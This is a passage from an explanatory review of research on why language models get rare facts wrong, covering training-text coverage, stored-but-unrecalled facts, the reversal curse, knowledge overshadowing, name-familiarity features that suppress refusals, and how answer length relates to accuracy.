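All these models date from 2022 or earlier, when developers trained the largest models on hundreds of billions of tokens. Developers trained Llama 3.1 405B on many times as much text and gave it far more post-training than GPT-Neo had. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also reports that frontier models have stored most rare facts, which would make the 10¹⁸ estimate a poor guide to how much they have stored. The studies from 2022 and 2023 are still strong evidence that text coverage matters, but their accuracy figures don't apply to current chatbots.

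### Newer counts in open text

The *LMEnt* (2025) corpus contains 3.6 billion tokens and 7.3 million subjects. Only about 13,000 of those subjects have more than 1,000 hyperlinks pointing to them, while almost a million have exactly one.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with ten models whose training text is public. The largest, OLMo 2 32B, has 32 billion parameters. The researchers counted mentions of each subject in the Pile, GPT-Neo's training text, and in a random 10% of OLMo 2's training documents. All ten models answered more accurately about subjects with more mentions.

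The relationship was weak, though, with a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.15 between mentions of the subject and accuracy once Nishida and colleagues had allowed for how often the particular name in the question appears. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the new count covers mentions of the subject whether or not the answer appears nearby, and Kandpal and colleagues had found that counting documents by subject alone was uninformative for the rarest facts. The analysis also covered only about 2,100 of the 14,672 facts, because Nishida and colleagues had to drop names that the linker never found. The dropped names probably included those of the most obscure subjects.

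The study's main finding is that a model's accuracy can depend on which name a question uses for the same subject. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. In a preliminary test of the same model, switching to another name for the same subject changed whether the answer was right in 23.7% of cases. Small spelling changes did little harm to accuracy, but abbreviations and alternative names often reduced it, even in strong models. This could matter in medicine, where a rare disease may be known by a descriptive name, an abbreviation or the name of the doctor who described it.

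Counting how often a fact appears in only one language can also be misleading. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a link between how often a fact appears in the training text and how accurately the model recalls it. This link held in all 12 languages the paper covers and appeared early in training. Still, in some languages the model got many facts right that were rarely stated in that language, mainly because it had learned them from text in another language.

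For medicine, the closest evidence comes from *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), which tested whether models can expand the abbreviations doctors use in patients' notes. For each abbreviation, the study estimated how often it appears with its meaning in open training text. These estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model, compared with 0.44 to 0.66 for raw counts. Larger versions of LLaMA, Meta's open model, were still reasonably accurate on terms with few examples.

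The same study compared Dolma, an open collection of training text, with a database of hospital notes. An abbreviation's frequency in one had almost no relationship with its frequency in the other (a correlation of 0.15, which could easily be chance). So a term that doctors write every day may be rare in the text that models learn from. Similarly, how common a disease is may not match how often that text covers it.

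### Court cases

Law offers another kind of test because people write much more about some court cases than others. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues sampled 5,000 cases from each of three levels of US federal courts: district courts, which hear most cases first; courts of appeals, which review their decisions; and the Supreme Court, the highest court. They asked four models available in 2023 more than 800,000 questions. On direct, checkable questions about a random case, the share of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. Overall, errors were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases.

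The individual questions are less consistent. These are GPT-4's error rates when the prompt included a few example questions and answers:

| Question | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Name a case that the opinion cites | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| What is the case's citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |

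The question about the court exaggerates the effect of text coverage. The prompt contained the citation, which reveals the level of the court. A random guess at that level would never be wrong for the one Supreme Court, but would be wrong 92% of the time for the 13 courts of appeals and 99% of the time for the 94 district courts. The questions about authors and cited cases show a gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts, but none in the expected direction between the courts of appeals and the district courts.

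The pattern was reversed for citations, with the fewest errors for district courts. One possible reason is that Dahl and colleagues did not count "I don't know" as an error. They report that such replies were generally rare, but some results are hard to explain without them. When GPT-4 was asked to quote from a lower court's opinion without first seeing examples, its error rate was 0.1%. With examples, it was 64% for courts of appeals and 74% for district courts. It seems unlikely that the examples made GPT-4 less able to recall the opinions, so it had probably been declining to quote them when it had no examples.

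Comparing Supreme Court cases with each other is more informative because the court and the questions stay the same. Dahl and colleagues ranked the cases by PageRank, a score that is higher for cases cited by many others, especially by high-scoring ones. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell especially sharply above the 90th percentile. A lawyer who tested a chatbot on a few landmark decisions would therefore greatly overestimate its accuracy.

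Errors were least common for decisions from 1953 to 1969 and most common for the oldest and newest ones. Fewer people may have written about the newest decisions by the time developers collected the training text.

Among the courts of appeals, the models did relatively well on the influential, busy courts covering New York, Pennsylvania and California. But they did worst on the court for Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential. Dahl and colleagues call this counterintuitive. A court's standing among lawyers is only an indirect measure of how much text states the facts about its cases.

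When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, the models also named a small number of justices far too often. This resembles the finding in *Popular but Wrong* that models tend to replace the right answer with something better known. The match is imperfect because PaLM 2 most often named John McLean, who is known more for his dissents than for his majority opinions.

### Past societies

Hauser, Kondor and colleagues (2024) tested language models' historical knowledge in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, using the Seshat databank, which records features of more than 600 past societies. A typical question is whether a society had writing in a given period. The model chooses between present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, with "inferred" meaning that the evidence is indirect. The benchmark has about 36,000 of these data points.

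Hauser and colleagues averaged accuracy over the four possible answers, so that a model couldn't score well by always picking the most common one. Seven models scored between 33.6% and 46.0%, compared with 25% for guessing. When only "present" and "absent" counted, the best score was 63.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

GPT-4 Turbo, the best model overall, scored as follows:

| Region or period | Score |
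|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% |
| Europe | 44.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% |
| Oceania | 38.0% |
| 8000–6000 BCE | 55.3% |
| 1500–2000 CE | 38.7% |

The low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa fit the idea that text coverage affects accuracy, since historians have researched both regions less than Europe or North America. Europe's score fits less well, but its average includes Iceland and the Lena River valley in Siberia as well as Latium and the Paris basin, so the region may be too broad to show the effect.

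Models were more accurate on earlier periods, the reverse of what text coverage would predict, since recent centuries are far better documented. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the recent record makes it harder for models. Questions about early periods may also be easier to work out. A model can infer that a farming village of 7000 BCE had no firearms without having read about that village. Period is therefore a poor proxy for text coverage here, for much the same reason that popularity made no difference to PopQA's questions about countries.

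Newer work extends the evidence to other languages. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026), which introduces a test based on Polish school-leaving exams, reports that models did worse on the history of non-English-speaking countries, including France, in a 2025 benchmark called HiBenchLLM. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models with 400 expert-written questions about China's imperial examinations, and even the strongest struggled with complex research questions. The test has no well-covered subject for comparison, so the cause could be the difficulty of the questions as much as a lack of training text.

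The history results may be out of date for another reason. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), researchers had not yet systematically tested dedicated reasoning models, which generate thinking before they answer, on historical tasks.

### Current models and secret training text

The evidence that more text makes a model more accurate is strongest for models that researchers can retrain. People outside the companies can't plot a current commercial chatbot's accuracy against the amount of training text, as researchers did for BLOOM. They can only check whether accuracy falls on subjects that seem to have little text. GPT-5 was less accurate on obscure rivers, disasters and cars, but GPT-5.4's factual precision was slightly higher on less popular subjects. It is still reasonable to expect some decline on obscure subjects, particularly for facts that a model can't guess.

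When a model's training text is unavailable, counts from open text can partly substitute for counts from the training text. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that they ranked questions in nearly the same order by number of relevant documents, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, so a subject that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others. For GPT-3, whose training text is secret, they scaled up the counts from one of the five, OpenWebText, because its makers had used a collection method similar to the one reported for GPT-3. They put those results in an appendix because the estimates were uncertain. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) also explored whether counts from Dolma can stand in for the unknown training data of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba.

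This approach works only if a company's private text resembles the open collections. If the company has added licensed medical journals or textbooks, a disease that is rare on the open web could be covered much better than the counts suggest. Outsiders can't run removal experiments on these models either, because they would need the original text and the means to retrain them.

*Diagnosing our datasets* includes the abbreviation AVSS, hospital shorthand for "afebrile, vital signs stable", meaning that a patient has no fever and normal readings. Two large open collections of text never contain the abbreviation together with its meaning, and every model in the study got it wrong except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from Anthropic. Claude's training text may have included the phrase, or the model may have inferred it from similar abbreviations. Outsiders can't tell which because they don't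 have access to that text.

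## Facts a model has stored but cannot produce

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but failed to produce it. More training text would help with a fact the model never learned, but it might do little for one already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by researchers at Google and the Technion in Israel, distinguishes these cases using only a model's answers, so its method works on commercial models whose training text is secret.

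### Testing what a model has stored

The Google team took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. One of them is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the team gave it the Wikipedia passage, stopping just before Paterson's name, and had it continue the text. In a variant, they replaced the last sentence of the passage with a question about the bassist's name. Both prompts closely match text the model was probably trained on, which gives it the best chance of producing the name.

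To test recall, the team took the passage away and asked four questions. In two of them, the team asked in different words for the name of the bassist who formed Love and Money. In the other two, it asked which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. A question is "direct" if it follows the order of the original text, from band to bassist, and "reverse" if it goes from bassist to band.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, graded the answers. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either passage task are right. It counts as recalled only if more than half are right for all four questions. The team tested 13 models and collected more than 4 million answers. These are the results for six of the models, as shares of all the facts:

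| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

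When they answered without thinking first, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts even though it had encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, but it encoded and recalled fewer facts.

Larger models store many more facts, but they can't produce all of them on request. The Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters encoded 62 percentage points more of the facts than the version with 1 billion. It recalled only 43 points more, even with thinking.

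The test probably makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is, because a strong model may sometimes infer the missing name from the passage of about 100 words without having stored the fact. The team tried to prevent this by choosing details that are hard to guess, and the smallest Gemma model's score of 14% suggests that the passages don't make the answers obvious. But a larger model can infer more from the same passage.

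The requirement for recall is also strict. A model that always names a band's bassist, but can't name the band when given the bassist, counts as failing to recall the fact. When the larger models answered without thinking, 40% to 50% of their recall failures occurred only on questions that reversed the order of the text. So in many of the cases counted as failures, the model did produce the fact when the question followed that order.

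### Rare facts on Wikipedia

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages.

Multiplying these figures shows that the model could recall about 60% of all rare facts and 84% of all popular ones. Nearly all of this 24-point gap comes from recall, because encoding rare facts as often as popular ones would have narrowed it by only about 3 points.

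In the largest models, accuracy may therefore rise with the number of relevant documents mainly because extra documents make a stored fact easier to recall. The team found that smaller models such as Gemma 3 4B had stored far fewer of the facts, so missing facts probably explain more of the errors that Kandpal and colleagues saw in models from 2022.

These results can't easily be applied to specialist subjects. Developers nearly always train on Wikipedia, and many other websites copy its text. A fact from the opening paragraph of even a rarely viewed page therefore appears in more training text than most specialist facts. The team describes the facts it tested as relatively prominent and warns that the findings may not hold for other kinds of text. The 95% to 98% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many facts about rare diseases GPT-5 or Gemini 3 has stored.

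Researchers could answer that question by running the same procedure on medical text. The team designed it to work with other collections of text and estimates that a full test costs about $500 per frontier model.

### Why reverse questions are harder

Models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B, a problem earlier research called the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question was direct, but 74% when it was reversed. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reversed questions.

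This is probably because next-word prediction works in only one direction. The Wikipedia page names Love and Money first and Bobby Paterson later, so it trains the model to produce the bassist's name from the band's. Only text that mentions Paterson first trains the reverse, and there may be very little of it. Similarly, medical articles usually name a disease before listing its symptoms, but a doctor making a diagnosis starts from the symptoms.

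Researchers have disagreed about whether models learn the reverse link at all. The Google team tested this with multiple-choice versions of the questions. If a model had no link from Paterson to the band, it should also do poorly at picking the band from a list. But reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in this format, and for nine models they were easier. The team concludes that the models had learned the link in both directions but had trouble using it to produce an answer.

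That conclusion may be too strong, because a multiple-choice question gives the model help. In the Love and Money example, one of the four options is Friends Again, which already appears in the question, so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about Paterson. The results show that the models had some trace of the reverse link, but not necessarily the whole fact.

Rewording a question made much less difference than reversing it. The team ran 104 comparisons between formal and conversational wording and found no significant effect. This need not contradict the findings of Nishida and colleagues, who changed the name in the question. A reworded question can keep the same names, as the Love and Money questions do.

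### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall without it. It helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of encoded rare facts by 20 points, to about 83%, close to its recall of popular facts without thinking. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

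These questions require no calculation or chain of reasoning, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help with them. The team considered three explanations, using the question of where the rock band Oasis played its first show (the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester).

The models trained to think gave the right answer more consistently when they used thinking. More varied answers can't explain that, though they could make it more likely that one of eight happens to be right.

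A model might instead work out the answer without having stored the fact about the first show. It could use other facts, for example that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. However, models that used thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded.

The team favours a third explanation, that thinking helps the model reach a fact it has stored. Text about the band's early days in Manchester resembles the passages from which the model learned the fact, so generating such text could make "the Boardwalk" a more probable continuation. The evidence fits this account but isn't conclusive because, as the team acknowledges, a model that hasn't stored one fact about a subject may also lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

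The benefit may also depend on special training. When asked to reason step by step, Gemma 3 models, which don't have this training, were more likely to give the right answer at least once but less likely to give it consistently.

### When sources disagree

Some facts have more than one published version. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can give all of them. They started with web pages that developers' quality filters would normally remove from training text. They chose these pages because they contain many facts that few other documents mention. They then used language models to search the pages for contradictions, and kept a contradiction only if independent, authoritative sources supported both versions and human reviewers approved it.

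This produced 1,094 questions. One is about Mother Teresa's birth date, which one website gives as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. An answer fails if it contains an error or gives none of the versions. Otherwise, it is complete if it gives every version and partial if it gives only some.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
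| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did best of the 32 models. Like the other leading models, it almost always gave at least one version but left out another on nearly half the questions. The larger of the two Qwen models failed much less often than the smaller one, but many of its additional answers were partial. Pan and colleagues found 206 questions for which none of the 32 models gave every version.

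Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their collection supported each version. When the more common version had more support, models failed less often but gave more partial answers. When the less common version had more support, models gave more complete answers. These are correlations from one open collection, which may differ from each model's training text.

A partial answer isn't always a fault. Mother Teresa was born on only one day, so an answer that gives just the correct date may serve a reader better than one that also gives the wrong date. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the versions may come from errors in the sources. An omission matters more when the disagreement reflects real uncertainty. If two small studies of a rare disease report different ages of onset, an answer that gives only one makes the evidence look more settled than it is.

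The test doesn't separately check what a model has stored, so a model may have stored the version it left out. The effect of thinking suggests that this happens often. Thinking raised the share of complete answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, by 14 points, although the model had no access to documents. It slightly reduced the share for the two smallest Qwen models. In some cases, a model treated one version as the consensus in its thinking and then left the other out of its answer.

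### Common subjects that displace rare ones

A well-known subject can also displace a similar but rarer one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) found that when a model has learned related facts, it tends to produce the more frequent ones in place of the rarer ones, which leads to false statements. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as one part of the prompt dominating the model's attention, so the model applies a common pattern too widely.

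Multiple sclerosis and neuromyelitis optica offer an untested example. Both diseases can damage the optic nerves and spinal cord, but neuromyelitis optica is much rarer. A question about its long-term treatment would share many words with questions about multiple sclerosis, such as "relapse", "optic nerve" and "immune system", and far more training text connects those words with drugs for multiple sclerosis. A model might therefore suggest interferon beta, a long-established treatment for multiple sclerosis that can make neuromyelitis optica worse. This could happen even if the model had encoded the right treatment and could name it when completing the text of a review article.

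*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* gives a formula for how often such errors occur:

R = α × log(P/P꜀)

Here R is the rate of these errors, and P is how popular the dominant knowledge is relative to the rarer knowledge. The constant α sets how steeply the rate rises, and P꜀ is the value of P at which the formula gives a rate of zero. In this formula, raising P from 10 to 100 adds as much to the error rate as raising it from 100 to 1,000. The formula can hold only over a limited range, because otherwise the rate would eventually exceed 100%.

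The researchers found the same kind of relationship with the relative length of the knowledge and with model size. The effect of size is surprising because larger models generally store and recall more facts. One possible explanation is that a larger model also learns common patterns more thoroughly. It would then make fewer errors overall, but a greater share of its answers about closely related subjects would follow the dominant pattern.

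Overshadowing could help explain why so many of ChatGPT's wrong answers in *Popular but Wrong* named something better known than the correct answer. But a model that had never learned the correct answer could make the same mistakes, so the pattern alone doesn't show that ChatGPT had stored it.

### How a familiar name can prevent a refusal

A model could avoid many of these errors by declining to answer. Researchers who study models' internal workings have found that this decision depends partly on whether the model recognises the name in the question.

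Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of such recognition in the earlier Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details about it right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

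Across all four categories, one feature was active almost only on known names and another almost only on unknown ones. For example, the first responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and the second to the invented title "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the smallest Gemma 2 model answered 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly every question. In a separate example, it even made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. The unaltered model declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it invented an answer when the known-name feature was turned up. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

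The features came from the base model, yet they controlled refusals in the post-trained version. Post-training therefore seems to have used an existing signal, which is consistent with Du's finding that post-training changes how a model refuses more than where it stores facts.

The same features also affected recall. Turning up the unknown-name feature weakened the connection between a name and the parts of the model that retrieve details about it, even for known names. If a rarely used name for a disease fails to activate the known-name feature, stored facts about the disease might therefore be harder to recall. Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this, but it would fit the results of Nishida and colleagues.

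Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). For example, when the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which then contributed to the answer "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

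In Anthropic's explanation of hallucination, Claude declines to answer by default, but features for familiar names suppress this default. If a name is familiar but the relevant fact is missing, these features may still suppress the default, and the model then generates a plausible answer. This could easily happen with a rare disease that many lists and indexes name but few documents explain.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their successes as proof that a mechanism exists in some cases, but don't claim that it is general.

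*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a name can be familiar to a model that lacks the facts. The study tested four Polish models with between 1.5 billion and 11 billion parameters on 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The researchers measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it began to answer. In every model, this measure distinguished the famous athlete from the invented one in at least 94% of possible pairs. But the smallest model gave a fully correct answer about none of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest about only 19. Under a more lenient standard, the figures were 6 and 33.

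Internal signals are less useful for predicting which answers about familiar names will be wrong. The concentration measure predicted these errors inconsistently. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, active at the end of the question, that tended to be stronger before wrong answers. But when they compared a wrong answer with a right one, the feature was stronger before the wrong answer only about 73% of the time.

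A model may answer a question even when it has a strong signal that the subject is unfamiliar. The Polish models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, a third of them about people who don't exist. The models declined only twice and hedged once. Their post-training had apparently not taught them to act on the signal.

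## Whether longer and more detailed answers are more accurate

If a model keeps answering after it runs out of reliable facts, asking it for longer answers should make it less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it for biographies of the 183 people in the FActScore test and for descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words.

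In the biographies, factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

Part of this fall may come from the scoring. Software compared each claim with a Wikipedia page, ran a Google search if the page didn't support it, and counted the claim as false if the search didn't support it either. On a sample of 786 claims, its verdicts matched the majority view of three human checkers 89% of the time, compared with 70% for the original FActScore method. But the details that appear only in longer answers are probably more obscure, so some of those counted as false may be true but hard to find. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their sources may lack specialist knowledge, which would matter more for claims about a rare disease than for claims about an actor.

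### True and false claims in a longer answer

The number of errors can change a lot even when precision falls by only four percentage points. The table uses the precision figures for biographies and an assumed 12 claims per 100 words. The last column also relies on the assumption that a longer answer keeps all the claims of the shorter one.

| Length | Claims | True | False | Precision of the added claims |
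|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 12 | 11.3 | 0.7 | – |
| 200 words | 24 | 22.1 | 1.9 | 90% |
| 500 words | 60 | 54.3 | 5.7 | 89% |

The 500-word biography has nearly five times as many true claims as the 100-word one, but also more than eight times as many false ones. Someone preparing questions for a specialist may want the 43 extra true claims, but the five extra false ones are a greater risk to someone about to take a medicine.

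On these assumptions, GPT-4o started with unusually reliable material and then made errors at a nearly constant rate, rather than getting steadily worse as it wrote.

### What causes the fall

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations. An early mistake could lead to later ones (error propagation). The growing text could make it harder for the model to stay accurate (long context). Or the model could give its most reliable facts first and less certain ones later (facts exhaustion).

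They looked for error propagation in two ways. When one claim was false, the next was slightly more likely to be false, with a correlation of about 0.1, but claims further apart had no significant link. They then made the opening sentence of each biography less accurate, for example by changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from both the original and the altered sentence.

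| Part of the biography | Precision with the original opening | Precision with the altered opening |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

Opening with a false birthday did almost no harm to the rest of the actor's biography, but little else in it depends on the exact date. An early error about his profession could do more damage, as could naming the wrong type of disease at the start of a medical answer.

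Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of long context by asking for biographies in two sections. The first covered the person's early or personal life and varied from about 100 to 500 words. The second covered the person's career in 200 words, and they scored only that section. Its precision stayed between 92.2% and 92.8% regardless of the first section's length. This rules out a large effect at these lengths, but some current answers run to thousands of words.

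To test facts exhaustion, the researchers compared biographies of about 400 words on one topic with biographies of the same length split between two topics. For the actor Doug Sheehan, one pair of requests asked for 400 words on his early life and 400 on his career. In the other pair, each request asked for 200 words on each topic, with the order reversed the second time. Each pair therefore produced about 800 words, half on each topic. Precision for early life and career was 86.0% when each answer covered one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%.

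Every answer was about equally long, so total length can't explain the difference. The answers varied in how much GPT-4o had to write about one topic at a time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that facts exhaustion is the main cause of the fall in accuracy, but acknowledge that they couldn't examine the model's stored knowledge directly.

One of their examples fits this explanation poorly. In a 100-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that his term as chief justice in Andhra Pradesh began in February 2010. In the 200-word version, it wrongly said he took the post in 2009. The model hadn't run out of facts about the appointment, because it gave a different date in the shorter answer, so the error looks more like a failure of recall.

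### Several facts in one answer

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, compared models' short and long answers on the same facts. They wrote five questions about each of 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure. The questions about the Punic Wars include when the first war took place and who the famous Carthaginian general was. They gave 16 open models, with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the five questions on each topic both separately and in a single request.

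Nearly all the models did better when they answered the questions separately. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. This drop is much steeper than GPT-4o's, but the two studies measure different things. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues counted a fact as wrong if the answer left it out, so some of the drop may come from small models skipping parts of the request. Still, a user who needs one fact may get a more accurate answer by asking for it alone.

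Right and wrong answers also clustered. The models got the next fact right 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, and 24% of the time after three wrong ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as errors compounding, but differences between topics could produce the same pattern. A model that knows little about an obscure topic will get most of its five facts wrong even if no error influences another. The test with altered biographies avoids this problem because it compares two versions of the same person's life.

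More recent evidence conflicts with the conclusions about GPT-4o. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also found that models were more accurate early in an answer than later. Later accuracy was lower when the earlier text contained more errors. Among answers with the same share of errors so far, accuracy also fell as the preceding text grew longer. This suggests that error propagation and long context both reduce accuracy. Differences in the kind of task could explain part of the disagreement, since errors should spread further when each statement builds on the one before.

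GPT-4o is also an old model. The nearest thing to a newer replication is *Beyond Questions*, which tested 20 models in September and October 2026. In one experiment, three models were told to give increasing numbers of statements about each subject, on the theory that precision would fall as completeness rose. These instructions had only a limited effect. But the models wrote short database-style statements, so the experiment doesn't show whether a current chatbot still loses about four points over 500 words of prose.

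### Long replies to questions with short answers

Length may be a better guide to accuracy when a question needs only a word or two in reply. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o gave verbose replies to 29% of the questions on average, ranging from 15% to 50% across the five question sets.

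Zhang, Das and Zhang found that verbose replies were less accurate, scoring about 12 points lower on average than concise ones. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. Longer replies have more chances to include the right words, so stricter scoring would probably widen the gap. There were exceptions, such as one question set on which the verbose replies of Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, scored 9 points higher than its concise ones.

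The extra words often took the place of an answer. When asked what costumes the teenagers in a story have to wear, a model replied "Pig, donkey, rabbit", but the correct answer was bunny costumes. A model asked for the size of a dataset replied that it was very large. Other replies repeated the question or added details and formatting.

Zhang, Das and Zhang computed uncertainty from models' outputs and found that longer replies went with greater uncertainty in all four models they examined for this relationship. They suggest that when no answer stands out, a model may begin with a safe but uninformative word, such as one from the question, and then need more words to finish the sentence. However, four of the five question sets came with a source text, so most of the errors were failures to find an answer in a document rather than gaps in what the model had learned.

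*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested whether the length of an answer could be used to detect errors when models answer questions from memory. It used two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and three sets of short factual questions. A detector's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so random guessing scores 50%.

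| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 67% | 69% |
| Average length of ten answers to the same question | 72% | 71% |
| How much the ten answers differ in meaning | 77% | 73% |

Length did surprisingly well for such a simple measure, but it would still often mislead a reader. The study also counted refusals as wrong answers. A sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is longer than an answer that is just a name or a date, so length may partly have detected refusals rather than false statements.

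A small experiment in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), with 50 answers per condition, points the other way. It tested whether documents given to the model supported its answers. Concise answers had better support than verbose ones, but after an adjustment for length, verbose answers had better support. The paper attributes the original advantage to concise answers having fewer claims to check. However, a user who asks for a brief answer does get fewer claims, so the unadjusted comparison is closer to what that user would experience.

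These studies mostly concern replies that are longer than the question requires. A description of a disease has no correct length, so the studies give little reason to trust a 12-sentence description less than a 10-sentence one.

### Whether length reflects how much a model has read

Readers might naturally assume that a model writes more about a subject because its training text contained more about it, and so take a long answer as a sign of good coverage.

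*Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) offers some support for this. It extracted facts about people from a language model, using the same procedure for famous and obscure people. The number of facts it obtained about a person correlated at 0.61 with the number in Wikidata. But systematic extraction is very different from asking an ordinary question, and the number of facts doesn't measure the length of an answer.

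The link between length and accuracy seems much weaker in ordinary answers. In the test by Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 made 9% fewer claims about obscure rivers than about famous ones. But multiplying the number of claims by the share supported on the river's own page suggests that supported claims fell by more than a third, from about 22 to about 14 per answer. For cars, total claims fell by 1% and supported claims by about 19%.

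None of these studies compares the length of ordinary answers with counts of training documents, so they provide no direct evidence for or against the assumption. FActScore's comparison of famous and obscure people shows how precision changes with rarity, not length. None of the studies covers diseases.

*Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) helps explain why models give detailed answers even on subjects they have learned little about. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers should be informative but shouldn't say things they lack evidence for. Someone who isn't sure that a colleague was born in Leeds can retreat to saying that she was born in England. The study found internal signals of whether a subject was within a model's knowledge, much as Ferrando and colleagues had. Yet the model overwhelmingly preferred specific completions to general ones, even for subjects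 outside its knowledge, which makes detail a poor guide to accuracy.

### The same length for two diseases

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can give as many as 20 claims about each of two diseases. It has reliably learned 20 facts about disease A but only five about disease B. It gives the facts it has learned before it starts guessing, and 95% of those claims are true, compared with 40% of its guesses.

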